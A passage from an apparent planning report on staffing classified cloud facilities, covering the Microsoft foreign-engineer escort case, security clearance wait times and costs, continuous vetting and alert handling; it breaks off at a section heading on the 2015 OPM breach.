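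Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud systems within days of the first report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used similar escorting in its cloud for other federal agencies. Parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used that cloud, and the company suggested it would stop using engineers in China there too.

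In August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security. According to ProPublica, however, the department said escorted engineers from other countries might be an acceptable risk. Microsoft had engineers in India and the European Union doing similar work.

New rules in September still allowed escorting but tightened the requirements. ProPublica reported that the department's security guide for cloud companies now allows only personnel from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts must be technically qualified in the code, system or technology involved. Companies must also keep logs that identify the escort and the foreign worker, the worker's country of origin, and the commands they ran.

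Congress then put a ban into the annual defense policy law, which the president signed on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* identifies the ban as Section 1692 and says it covers maintenance and any direct or indirect access. The ban therefore seems to cover sending commands through an escort.

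Accounts differ on whom the ban covers. GovWin IQ refers to citizens of "foreign countries of concern". ProPublica refers to people based in China and other adversarial countries, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) also describes a test of physical location. A citizenship test would cover a Chinese citizen living in Seattle but not an American working in Beijing, and a location test would do the reverse. A vendor needs to check the statute before it assigns staff.

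### Whether the escort can recognize harm

An escort can protect a site only if they can recognize a harmful act in time to stop it. The government had advised using such escorts long before the Microsoft case. Federal guidelines for on-site IT maintenance, which ProPublica quotes, call for escorts who are "technically qualified" as well as cleared. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires "technically knowledgeable" escorts for uncleared people who install or maintain telecommunications equipment in a SCIF.

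Almost any attentive escort can notice a painter who takes out a phone or opens the wrong door. Noticing that a mechanic has set a breaker wrongly takes an electrician, so a site's own power and cooling technicians make better escorts for that work than staff from a general pool. A firmware update is even harder to supervise, since even an expert can't tell what it does by watching someone install it. The site has to check the file beforehand, and the escort has to make sure the engineer installs only that file.

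To judge each command during live software work, an escort needs much of the engineer's own skill. Cleared people with that skill are scarce and expensive, and a vendor that finds one may do better to hire that person as an operator. Escorting therefore does little to reduce the number of skilled cleared people needed for software work, although it can greatly reduce the number needed for construction and building repairs.

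An isolated facility prevents the kind of screen-sharing session that Microsoft used, but an operator can still type commands that an outside expert dictates over the phone. If the operator doesn't understand them, the risk is much the same. It is safer for the expert to write out the procedure and test it on an unclassified copy of the system. A cleared operator who understands each step can then carry it out, and should refuse any step that nobody can explain.

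## Clearing a new hire, and what the wait costs

Escorted workers can't fill the permanent technical posts at an isolated facility. A vendor that can't find someone with the right clearance has to sponsor a new hire for one, which takes about eight months on average at the Top Secret level. SCI approval and a polygraph can add to that. The new employee may be on the payroll the whole time without working on a classified machine.

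### From job offer to first shift

Suppose a cloud company offers a hardware technician a job in a Top Secret region that an intelligence agency uses. The technician has never held a clearance. The process goes roughly as follows, though agencies differ on the order of the later steps.

The company's facility security officer first checks whether the technician has an earlier clearance that could transfer. If not, the officer requests one and names the contract that requires it. A late contract award therefore delays every hire that depends on it. The federal regulation lets a company submit a request for someone who has accepted a written job offer but hasn't started, so the technician may be able to spend part of the wait in their old job.

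The technician then fills in Standard Form 86, which usually takes 3 to 10 days, plus another 2 to 5 if it needs correcting. These figures come from agency officials interviewed for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

A careless submission lengthens the wait. The Performance Accountability Council is a group of senior officials who oversee Trusted Workforce 2.0, the vetting reform that the government began in 2018. According to its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June, investigating agencies sent back 2.9 percent of submissions, and these took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. Common causes were incomplete packages, missing fingerprints and requests for the wrong level of investigation, all of which a security officer can check for beforehand.

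The government is replacing Standard Form 86 and two similar forms with a single Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which has simpler questions and will eventually come with some answers filled in from earlier records. DCSA began using it in April 2026 for the updates that people file every five years, and had collected just over 300 completed questionnaires by the end of June. The council plans to use it for all vetting by September 2027. A technician who applies in late 2026 will probably still fill out the old form.

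Fingerprint and automated record checks come back well before the full investigation ends. An agency can use them to make a preliminary determination, which lets a person start some work before the final decision. In April to June 2026, these determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret jobs, and 11 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret jobs. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of people can start before a final decision. However, only about half of agencies had supplied data, and the figure includes many jobs with no access to classified information.

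For classified work at a company, the equivalent is temporary eligibility, which used to be called an interim clearance. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, a post on the job board ClearedJobs.Net, sets out the limits:

- The checks must have found nothing that calls the person's eligibility into question.
- It normally lasts no more than a year, and the government can withdraw it without an appeal.
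- A temporary Top Secret clearance doesn't cover communications security material, such as encryption keys, unless the person also has a final Secret clearance.
- The agency that controls the SCI decides whether to accept a temporary clearance for it.

Temporary eligibility could get a technician into a Secret region within weeks, but the same technician may have to wait for the rest of the clearance process before working in a Top Secret region that holds a lot of sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

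The next step is the investigation. A Top Secret clearance needs a Tier 5 investigation, which includes field interviews, while a Secret clearance needs a Tier 3, which is mostly record checks. The Top Secret investigation averages 97 days for industry, meaning employees of companies with classified contracts. It is likely to take longer if the technician has lived abroad or former neighbors and supervisors are hard to find.

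Adjudication takes even longer, at 126 days, although it is mostly desk work. If adjudicators have doubts about debts or foreign contacts, they can send the file back for more interviews. Software already decides some simple cases, but the Performance Accountability Council's report for January to March describes rules only for Secret-level cases and moderate-risk positions without classified access. A Top Secret case probably still needs a human adjudicator.

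The technician now has a Top Secret clearance but still can't work in the region. The intelligence agency has to approve SCI access, and may also require a polygraph and a psychological or medical exam. Jones found no published figures for how long SCI approval takes. ClearanceJobs' *how long does it take to get a clearance q1 2026 update* (2026) lists polygraph scheduling among the queues where candidates get stuck. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's published hiring process, the polygraph comes before the background investigation, so it doesn't always add to the total wait.

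Finally, the new hire attends a security briefing, signs a nondisclosure agreement and gets a badge. These steps should take only a day or two if the company has booked the briefing in advance.

### When an existing clearance helps

Someone who already holds the right clearance can skip most of these steps. Within the Defense Department, DCSA took an average of 40 days to accept an existing clearance in the spring of 2019. By 2022 the average was one day, and it stayed there through March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplement for that quarter. It rose to about two days in the next quarter.

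Transfers to an intelligence agency are less predictable. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns its applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process, though an agency may reuse an investigation from the last seven years. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting, the automated checks on people who already hold clearances, can also stop a transfer.

| Candidate for a Top Secret region | Steps left | Likely wait |
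|---|---|---|
| Holds TS/SCI and the agency's polygraph | Transfer, briefing | Days, if the agency accepts them |
| Holds Top Secret only | SCI approval, perhaps a polygraph | No published average |
| Holds Secret | Top Secret investigation and everything after it | About eight months or more, but can do Secret work meanwhile |
| Holds no clearance | All of them | About eight months or more |

### Why the official waiting times disagree

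The eight months come from figures that DCSA presented to an industry advisory committee and that ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. A first Top Secret clearance for industry took an average of 243 days: 20 for initiation (the paperwork), 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days, including 117 for adjudication.

Other official figures are much lower, because they cover different people, different cases or only part of the process.

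| What the clock covers | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, start to finish | Reported September 2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Industry, start to finish | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, start to finish | Oct–Dec 2025 | Fastest 90% | 205 days | 92 days |
| Whole government, start to finish | Apr–June 2026, projected | Fastest 90% | 146 days | 82 days |
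| DCSA investigations only | Apr–June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |
| DCSA investigations only | Apr–June 2026 | Fastest 90% | 67 days | 49 days |

The "fastest 90%" measure goes back to a 2004 law. It leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and averages the rest. The council has started to count every case, which raised the average for high-risk investigations in April to June from 67 days to 82. Those two figures imply that the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days (10 × 82 − 9 × 67) for the investigation alone. If a company sponsors 300 people, about 30 could wait that long.

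Industry cases also take longer than the government-wide average. In October to December 2025, the gap was 22 days for Top Secret cases and 64 days for Secret cases. Both sets of figures for that quarter cover the fastest 90% of cases, so they are fairly comparable.

Much of the difference probably arises in adjudication. Jones quotes a government-wide breakdown for July to September 2025 in which adjudicating a Top Secret case took 40 days, while the latest figure for industry is 126 days. The periods and counting methods differ, but the counting method alone could explain the gap only if the slowest tenth of cases averaged 900 days. Most agencies adjudicate their own employees, but DCSA adjudicates both industry and the Defense Department, so company employees wait in one large queue.

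These figures exclude an agency's separate decision on SCI and the wait for its polygraph. ClearanceJobs estimated in March that with such delays many candidates wait six months to a year, and some Top Secret candidates longer. The intelligence agencies' own average of 9 to 12 months is consistent with that. A planner should allow about a year before a technician with no clearance works a first shift in a Top Secret region, and treat eight months as a good result.

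Industry still faces most of the old delay in clearing a new hire, because adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. More optimistic estimates tend to count only the investigation. In *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, Jones concluded that most older hiring budgets "price a delay that no longer exists" after observing that Top Secret investigations had fallen from 163 days in mid-2025 to 57 in early 2026.

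The 57-day figure also proved unreliable. The council's next report gave 90 days for the same quarter, again for the fastest 90%. The original report described the speed reached "by the end of the quarter", so its figure may have covered only the last few weeks.

### How much of the data was wrong

The GAO's audit, published in December 2025, found much larger errors. Its auditors checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had to report to ODNI for April to June 2024 against the agencies' records of individual cases. Of these, 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, together 63 percent of the total. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 percent.

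Some agencies made basic mistakes in the figures they reported. The Treasury Department reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government staff, but its records showed six. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractor personnel, but its records showed 142. The higher figure included continuous vetting decisions as well as new clearances.

The figures for waiting times were the worst. Auditors checked 42 and found 36 inaccurate, 30 of them because of a single mistake at DCSA. ODNI's guidance was to remove the 10% of cases with the longest total times, then calculate the average for every phase from the remaining cases. DCSA instead removed the slowest 10% separately for each phase.

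For example, suppose DCSA has ten cases. Nine take 10 days to initiate. The tenth takes 100 days but moves quickly afterwards, so another case has the longest total time. ODNI's method removes the case with the longest total time, so the 100-day initiation stays in and the average initiation time is 20 days. DCSA's method removes the 100-day initiation, so the average is 10 days.

The actual effect was usually smaller. For the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the mistake made an average initiation time of 36 days look like 28. But it led ODNI to conclude that the Defense Department had met a timeliness goal for contractor personnel when it had not. DCSA used the method from 2020 through 2024, affecting the timing data for 95 percent of clearances across the government.

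ODNI also started counting only when a person submitted the questionnaire, which left out up to 15 days spent filling it in and correcting it. ODNI planned to include that time from fiscal 2026.

The GAO didn't choose the agencies or statistics at random, so the 63 percent is not an error rate for the whole government. The seven agencies do, however, report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. The auditors also couldn't tell whether the case records were accurate, so they may have missed some errors.

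DCSA corrected its method for data from October 2024 onward, so the 2026 figures don't contain that mistake. ODNI still had no systematic way to check what agencies sent it, and it neither accepted nor rejected the GAO's four recommendations. Jones suggests that an employer also ask its security officer how long its own last five submissions took. Five cases are a small sample, but they went through the same offices and customers as the next hire's case will.

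### How a backlog forms

The number of investigations open at one time is the inventory. It follows from a rule in the mathematics of queues known as Little's law:

inventory = arrivals per day × days per case

If 100 cases arrive each day and each takes 50 days, about 5,000 are open at any moment. This calculation is exact only when as many cases finish as arrive, but it is useful for checking official data.

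In the year to March 2026, DCSA's volume was about 399,000 moderate-risk and 142,000 high-risk initial cases, or about 1,480 a day. At the end of March, 100,696 cases were open. Dividing the open cases by the daily volume gives about 68 days per case. The council's later all-case averages for that quarter were 61 days for moderate risk and 108 for high risk, or about 73 days weighted by volume. The two results are close, which makes the newer figures somewhat more credible.

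The same rule gives the number of cases DCSA can have open and still finish on schedule. Any cases above that number are backlog. At that volume of work, the limit is about 75,000 cases under the older goals of 40 days for moderate-risk cases and 80 for high-risk ones, and about 34,000 under the newer goals of 15 and 45 days. DCSA's target of 80,000 open cases by the end of September 2026 was close to the older limit. With 121,000 cases open in June, the backlog was about 46,000 by the older goals and 87,000 by the newer ones.

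A backlog grows whenever more cases arrive than investigators finish, even if the daily difference is small. It also shrinks slowly. An agency can submit a thousand requests in a day, but DCSA needs months to recruit and train investigators, and it has to keep up with new cases while it works through the old ones.

### From USIS to the 2026 low

In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran most background investigations and relied heavily on contractors, the largest of which was USIS. The Justice Department had accused USIS of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without the full quality review its contract required. Then hackers broke into USIS's network, and in September 2014 OPM decided not to renew the company's contracts.

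OPM lost much of its capacity to investigate within weeks, while requests kept arriving. Its inventory of pending cases was about 190,000 in August 2014. It reached 725,000 in April 2018, according to congressional testimony by DCSA's acting director, reported by DefenseScoop. The theft of OPM's vetting records, discovered in 2015, added to the disruption.

The government then hired more investigators, grouped interviews by location and replaced many periodic reinvestigations with automated checks. The inventory fell for several years but rose again to about 291,000 in September 2024. By then, Top Secret investigations took an average of 169 days and Secret ones took 68, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog*.

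DCSA set up the "tiger team" in that headline to find steps it could streamline. Smith (2025) reported that the inventory was down to 222,700 by April 2025, and that DCSA credited the team's changes for the drop. The inventory reached a low of about 98,000 in January 2026.

The fall from 725,000 to 98,000 somewhat overstates the improvement, because figures since 2022 cover only initial cases, while earlier ones also include reinvestigations and other types. The excluded cases have averaged about a tenth of the total since 2022 and were probably a larger share in 2018, but most of the fall must still be real.

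The Defense Department has been developing a new computer system for background investigations since 2016. In February, Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the project still needed attention from its leaders. The reformers need the system to extend automated preliminary determinations and to measure clearance transfers across the government.

### Why the inventory is rising again

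In the spring of 2026 DCSA expected the inventory to fall over the summer. Instead it rose, to 121,000 open cases according to the council's main report for April to June, or to more than 152,000 according to its supplement for the same quarter.

Follow-up investigations of continuous vetting alerts probably account for most of the difference. The supplement lists 27,000 of these cases, up from 9,000 earlier in the quarter. Adding them to the 121,000 gives 148,000 and leaves about 4,000 unexplained, which could be leftover reinvestigations or other minor types. But the council doesn't reconcile the two totals, and a footnote in the supplement describes its count as initial cases only.

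If this explanation is right, the rise since January was smaller than it looks. The supplement compares the 152,000 with January's low of 98,000, an increase of 55 percent, but DCSA's acting director described the January figure as initial investigations only. Initial investigations alone rose to 121,000, an increase of about 23 percent.

That is still enough to slow new clearances. The supplement attributes part of the rise to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, and ClearanceJobs reported that industry had also submitted more requests since February. Follow-up cases probably take up the same investigators' time.

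The averages had not risen by June because they cover completed cases, many of which entered the queue when it was shorter. At 1,480 cases a day, 121,000 open cases are about 82 days of work, up from 68 in March. Unless DCSA finishes more cases per day, someone who applies now can expect a longer investigation than the latest averages.

A single vendor has little effect on this queue because even 300 Top Secret requests are less than one day's worth of high-risk cases nationwide. They could strain one agency's polygraph office more, since it handles far fewer people.

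### What the wait costs

The investigation is the cheapest part. DCSA (2025) set the prices that apply from October 1, 2026:

- A Tier 5 investigation, for Top Secret, costs $5,890. With adjudication, the Defense Department pays $6,240.
- A Tier 3 investigation, for Secret, costs $455, or $735 with adjudication.
- Priority service raises the Defense Department's Tier 5 price to $6,739. DCSA doesn't offer it for Tier 3.
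- Required coverage abroad adds $990 to any case.

DCSA had expected to raise its prices by 10 percent this year but kept them level after finding savings. Jones points out in *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* that DCSA bills government agencies, and that whether a company ends up bearing the fee depends on the contract. Jones argues that the larger cost for most employers is paying people while they wait for clearance.

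Suppose a vendor hires 300 people at $150,000 a year each, including benefits, and puts them on the payroll while they wait for a Top Secret clearance:

300 × $150,000 × 243 ÷ 365 ≈ $30 million

That is about $100,000 per person before anyone does any cleared work. The investigations, with adjudication, would cost $1.9 million. The total depends heavily on how long people wait:

| Case | Days on the payroll before cleared work | Cost for 300 people |
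|---|---|---|
| Temporary eligibility after a month (assumed) | 30 | $3.7 million |
| Secret, latest industry average | 197 | $24 million |
| Top Secret, latest industry average | 243 | $30 million |
| Top Secret, SCI and polygraph, if they take a year | 365 | $45 million |

Each day of waiting costs about $410 per person. If a questionnaire is returned and takes 12.5 days to resolve, the delay costs about $5,100, nearly as much as the investigation. Priority service costs $499 extra and would pay for itself if it saved two days, but the vendor has to persuade its government sponsor to order it.

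The cost is $30 million only if new hires do nothing useful while they wait. It would be lower for a large cloud company, which can train them or put them to work in its commercial data centers. If half of their time is productive, the cost falls to $15 million. A company whose only site is the isolated one has less work to offer them.

The vendor can avoid paying people to wait by making the job offer conditional on the clearance. Candidates then stay in their old jobs, but some will accept other offers before the clearance arrives. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government work because of the vetting process, but gives no figure. If one in five candidates dropped out, a vendor would need 375 to fill 300 posts. The federal rule against requesting more clearances than a contract requires makes it hard to sponsor the extra 75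 from the start.

Government agencies face the same problem. DiMolfetta reported in September that the US cybersecurity agency had chosen roughly 250 people who could not start until they were cleared, according to the agency's chief (*CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). The agency was trying to rebuild its workforce after cuts the year before.

Empty posts can cost far more than salaries if they delay the opening of a site. Suppose a site holds $10 billion of computers that will be useful for five years. Each day they sit idle for lack of cleared technicians wastes about $5.5 million of their value, so a week's delay would cost more than the entire $30 million in wages. Such a site's operator should be willing to spend heavily to get its first shifts cleared early.

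A vendor can instead offer higher pay to people who already have clearances. Waiting for a new Top Secret clearance costs about $100,000, so a vendor could pay a cleared recruit an extra $25,000 a year for four years and spend about the same. The recruit would also start months earlier. Hiring cleared people becomes less favorable if the recruit leaves after a year or two for a better offer, or if the vendor has to raise the pay of its existing cleared staff to match.

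## Keeping staff vetted after they are cleared

A security clearance is based on what investigators could learn by a certain date. A technician who passed in 2024 can run up gambling debts in 2025 and get arrested in 2026. The government used to look for such changes by reinvestigating every clearance holder at fixed intervals. It has replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks run throughout a person's employment and raise alerts. For the company that runs an isolated facility, an alert can mean an empty post or a blocked transfer, and the government has no deadline for resolving it.

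### The old rule and its failures

The old rule required a reinvestigation every five years for people with a Top Secret clearance and every ten years for people with a Secret clearance. In between, the government relied mostly on clearance holders, their co-workers and their employers to report problems. As a result, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), an agency might not discover misconduct for years. Even if every reinvestigation had started on time, a problem that arose at a random point in the cycle would have gone unexamined for an average of two and a half years at the Top Secret level and five at the Secret level.

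On September 16, 2013, Aaron Alexis killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard, which he had entered with a valid access card. He was a computer technician for a Navy subcontractor, The Experts, and held a Secret clearance. The Navy had granted it in March 2008, so his next reinvestigation was still years away. Police arrested him in Georgia later in 2008 for disorderly conduct and in Texas in 2010 after he fired a gun in his apartment. Neither arrest led officials to review his clearance.

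About six weeks before the shooting, Alexis told police in Newport, Rhode Island, that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The Experts briefly took him off the job but did not report the episode to the government.

Even when reinvestigations took place, they could miss things. The contractor USIS reinvestigated Edward Snowden in 2011, two years before he leaked Top Secret documents, and officials who later reviewed the work judged it incomplete.

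### From record check to decision

The government began enrolling people with clearances in continuous vetting in fiscal 2020. Suppose police arrest an enrolled hardware technician for drunk driving.

Technicians are enrolled in continuous vetting after they are granted a clearance. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, the automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility. A DCSA fact sheet (2022) describes suspicious financial activity and foreign travel as additions to the original criminal and terrorism checks.

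The arrest produces an alert. DCSA staff first check whether the alert is valid, including whether it concerns the right person, and decide whether it warrants further investigation. Some agencies do this for their own people. The U.S. Coast Guard's security center, for instance, assesses each alert and works out whether the person can supply information that would resolve it.

If the alert needs more work, investigators collect police and court records and may interview the technician. An adjudicator then weighs the facts. In its strategic plan for the next two years, DCSA (2026) promises more automation but commits to leaving every trust decision to a person.

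Most people keep their clearances. An adjudicator may decide that a single arrest, followed by treatment, doesn't make a technician untrustworthy, or may keep monitoring the case. In serious cases the government suspends the clearance while it investigates, and the technician loses access immediately.

A company employee has a right to contest a revocation. The government must set out its case in a Statement of Reasons, which lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals check before it goes out. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that over a year the lawyers reviewed 1,024 statements, including those against new applicants, and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. Nearly one in eleven was therefore inaccurate even after an investigation and an adjudicator's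 review, which is a good reason for an employer not to treat an alert as proof.

These protections apply to the clearance itself. An intelligence agency can separately withdraw access to its own SCI, so the technician could keep a Top Secret clearance and still be unable to work in the region.

### Arrests and Rap Back

The FBI's Rap Back (Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back) service makes the criminal checks faster. The FBI keeps an enrolled person's fingerprints and compares them with new ones that enter its database. When police fingerprint the technician after the arrest, the FBI can notify DCSA of the change in the technician's criminal record without waiting for a search.

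After a pilot with a few companies, DCSA (2026) extended the service to the rest of industry in three phases:

- Phase 1, from April 1, 2026, covers people whose fingerprints DCSA has taken in since May 6, 2018. It costs companies nothing.
- Phase 2 follows when Phase 1 is complete. It covers people whose fingerprints the FBI has had since June 2010, again at no cost.
- Phase 3 covers everyone else. It has no date yet, and companies may have to pay for new fingerprints.

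Facility security officers had to give every cleared employee the FBI's notices about the service by April 1 and record that they had done so. They must now also give the notices to new staff as part of onboarding. An operator that clears its workforce from scratch should have few problems, because everyone will have given fingerprints recently. An operator that recruits veterans of long-running programs may have some staff who must wait for Phase 3.

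Rap Back might have raised an alert about Alexis after the 2010 arrest. It would have missed what he told the police in Newport, because they did not arrest him.

### Changes that employees must report

Many relevant facts never reach a database, so a 2017 ODNI rule, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, requires clearance holders to report them. All holders must report private foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, any attempt to blackmail them or draw out classified information, and certain worrying behavior by other clearance holders. People with Secret or Top Secret clearances must also report arrests, bankruptcies and debts more than 120 days overdue. Top Secret holders must also report such things as a marriage, a new live-in partner, foreign property or an unusual gain of $10,000 or more.

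DCSA has launched an online portal meant to let people report directly to the government, which concerns company security officers. At the advisory committee's March meeting, one participant pointed out that these officers save investigators time by helping employees write complete reports and include facts in their own favor. The federal regulation also requires companies to report adverse information about their staff, but a company may not learn of that information if people report only to the government. DCSA had not answered these concerns when the Information Security Oversight Office published the minutes in June.

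Everyone must also update the long security questionnaire every five years. DCSA (2026) applied this rule to company employees at every clearance level in May, when it dropped their periodic reinvestigations. Staff with Secret clearances used to fill in the form only once every ten years, for a new investigation. A site with 300 cleared staff should expect about 60 updates a year.

### Progress of the reform

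Continuous vetting is part of the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, but it will finish those that agencies had already ordered. Reinvestigations were already rare by then. The Performance Accountability Council counted 7,716 scheduled in January to March 2025 and 73 in April to June 2026.

A full reinvestigation can still be useful after an alert. In March, the Department of Energy said it started one only when it could not resolve an alert or something an employee had reported.

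In its latest report, the council rated the reform "fair" on three of four goals and "poor" on the fourth, risk management. A "poor" rating means the reform fell significantly short of targets or delivery milestones. The council attributed this rating to delays in improving continuous vetting.

Much of the visible shortfall in continuous vetting is among people who have no clearance. The government had enrolled the people with clearances by the end of 2022. The council wanted all workers in nonsensitive public trust positions, which carry responsibility but no access to classified information, enrolled by September 2025, but only 54 percent were enrolled by June 2026.

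Cleared staff are at a stage that the Performance Accountability Council calls 1.5, and the council doesn't expect to move them to the full version, 2.0, until fiscal 2028. That date depends on DCSA's delayed computer system. A planner should therefore assume that the current checks will apply for at least the first year or two of a new site.

### The evidence that it works

The best figures are on speed. The Defense Department reported that it now collects potentially adverse information an average of three years sooner for Top Secret holders and seven years sooner for Secret holders. These gains exceed the average delays of two and a half and five years expected from reinvestigations done on schedule, possibly because many ran late. The improvement is large, especially for Secret holders, who had the longest gaps between reinvestigations.

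Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* quotes William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, on an alert about a person with ties to known or suspected terrorists. The alert led to an arrest and came eight years before the person's next scheduled reinvestigation. As of September 2024, agencies that GAO surveyed said the reform's main benefit was real-time information about their people.

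Each quarter, the council also separates alerts about matters that the person or someone else had already reported from alerts that gave the government new information. It concludes that the checks still produce useful information that nobody had reported. A large share of new information would mean that self-reporting misses a lot. That share would not measure how much of the information pointed to a real danger, because new information can include matters such as an unpaid medical bill.

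According to the March minutes, Homeland Security had about 337,000 people enrolled. The counts for its component agencies add up to about 15,000 alerts, apparently for one quarter, or about 4.5 alerts per 100 people. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported later figures in which the department classed 92 percent of its alerts as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent as high.

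Jamison also reports more than 500,000 alerts for the department in one quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. That is more than 30 times the March total and would mean more than one alert per enrolled person per quarter. The count may include raw database matches that reviewers dismiss almost immediately, which would also help explain the short review time. The March figures are safer for planning. In March, the component agencies' average review times ranged from about 15 to 71 days.

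Record checks can hardly detect the kind of threat Jack Teixeira posed. The government had enrolled the whole national security workforce in continuous vetting by the end of 2022, so Teixeira was very probably covered in early 2023, while he was still posting classified documents on Discord. Copying documents at work and sharing them with an online chat group creates no record of an arrest, debt or border crossing for the checks to find.

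Teixeira's supervisors had much better evidence. According to the Air Force inspector general's December 2023 report, members of his unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and, in January 2023, again saw him looking at material unrelated to his job. Some of those who knew did not tell the security officials who could have acted. The Experts had likewise known more about Alexis than was recorded in any database.

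Nobody can calculate how many such cases continuous vetting misses, because the number of clearance holders planning harm is unknown. The government also enrolled everyone with a clearance, which leaves no comparison group. A rising number of alerts could mean more misconduct, but it could equally mean that the government enrolled more people or checked more databases.

The jump in open follow-up investigations from 9,000 to 27,000 in the April to June quarter is just as ambiguous. If the rise took the full quarter, DCSA opened about 200 more of these cases a day than it closed. The extension of Rap Back to industry began in the same quarter and may have contributed. ClearanceJobs reported that attendees at the advisory committee's September meeting asked whether DCSA could separate out issues that came from Rap Back. DCSA promised better data on alerts in general.

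### What an open alert costs an employer

An employee with an unresolved alert can often stay in the same job, but LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the September meeting that open alerts had kept some employees from taking new positions or joining new programs. Companies have no service-level agreement with DCSA for these cases and no reliable estimate of how long one will take.

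DCSA's June plan sets no target for resolving alerts, though it does set targets for other work. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90 percent of companies for facility clearances within 14 days, and to beat the government's time targets for investigating people and deciding their cases.

DCSA officials said they have trouble reaching some of the people concerned, who may have changed employers or left their cleared jobs. Company representatives replied that others are still at work and easy to find, and that DCSA sometimes contacts the employee before it contacts the facility security officer. The officer usually has a current phone number and knows which cases are holding up a contract.

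Nearly a million company employees are enrolled. ClearanceJobs reported 984,000, while Jamison, relaying Federal News Network, reported 948,000. Both cite the same DCSA presentation, so one of them probably swapped two digits. The official minutes should show which figure is correct, but the Information Security Oversight Office had not announced them in its notices through early November. The difference is under 4 percent and would not change any staffing plan.

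The cost depends on whether the person has other work to do. If a technician who costs $150,000 a year, including benefits, has nothing to do during a 60-day wait for a transfer, the vendor loses about $25,000. The risk is higher for a vendor whose staff cover several agencies' systems, because each agency must approve them and an open alert can block any of those approvals.

Moves between agencies can cause delays even without an alert. Smith reported that the intelligence agencies recognize each other's continuous vetting only to a limited extent. If a company can't confirm a new hire's enrollment in DCSA's database, it may have to submit an updated questionnaire.

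### Planning for alerts at a site

The official figures allow a rough estimate for a site with 300 cleared staff.

| What to expect | Estimate for 300 staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New alerts per quarter | 13 | Homeland Security's rate in March |
| Medium- or high-risk alerts per quarter | 1 | 8 percent of those alerts |
| Alerts open at any time | 2 to 10 | Average review times of 15 to 71 days |
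| Follow-up investigations open at any time | 2 | DCSA's 27,000 cases among roughly 3.9 million enrolled people |

Data center technicians may differ from Homeland Security employees, and many of those employees were at an earlier stage of continuous vetting that had fewer checks. But a manager can expect a few open cases most of the time, and can expect someone to lose access without warning now and then.

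A site should name a deputy for every post that it can't leave empty, such as the person who controls the encryption keys, the only engineer who understands a cooling system, or the facility security officer. A deputy is useful only if they already have the same clearance and agency approvals as the person they would replace, and have passed the same polygraph. The federal rule against stockpiling clearances makes it hard to keep cleared people in reserve, so deputies should be cleared staff who normally work in other posts and regularly practice the critical one.

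The security officer should keep a log of known open cases, with the date each one started, the last contact with DCSA and any planned transfer that depends on it. Before promising an employee to a new program, the manager should ask the officer whether that employee has an open case. The company should make sure staff know they must answer investigators quickly, and encourage them to tell the officer when DCSA calls. It also helps to keep phone numbers and employment records up to date in DCSA's database.

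The company will not always know that a case exists. Contractors have long wanted agencies to share what automated checks find about their staff, but Federal News Network reported concerns about how employees could appeal if someone used the information against them. At the March meeting, industry members complained that a sharing policy had been in development for more than three years. ODNI's representative said the wording was final but the director had not yet signed it. In the meantime, supervisors need a simple way to report worrying behavior, and the officer has to pass those reports on.

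When the government suspends a clearance, or a cleared employee leaves, the company should remove the person's access the same day. Someone inside the isolated facility must disable the person's accounts there, because closing a central company account doesn't affect computers cut off from the corporate network. The site also has to cancel the badge, change any door or safe combinations the person knew, and replace shared passwords and keys. If the person could also log in from a secure room in another city, staff there need to act at the same time. A manager can test the procedure by timing it on a night shift, when the people who know how to do it are most likely to be at home.

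## Protecting vetting records after the 2015 OPM breach

In 2014 and 2015, intruders stole background investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In response, the government moved investigations to the Pentagon and started work on a computer system that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) still hasn't finished. The theft still matters for staffing isolated facilities because the stolen files cover many of the experienced people an employer might hire.

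### How the intruders got in

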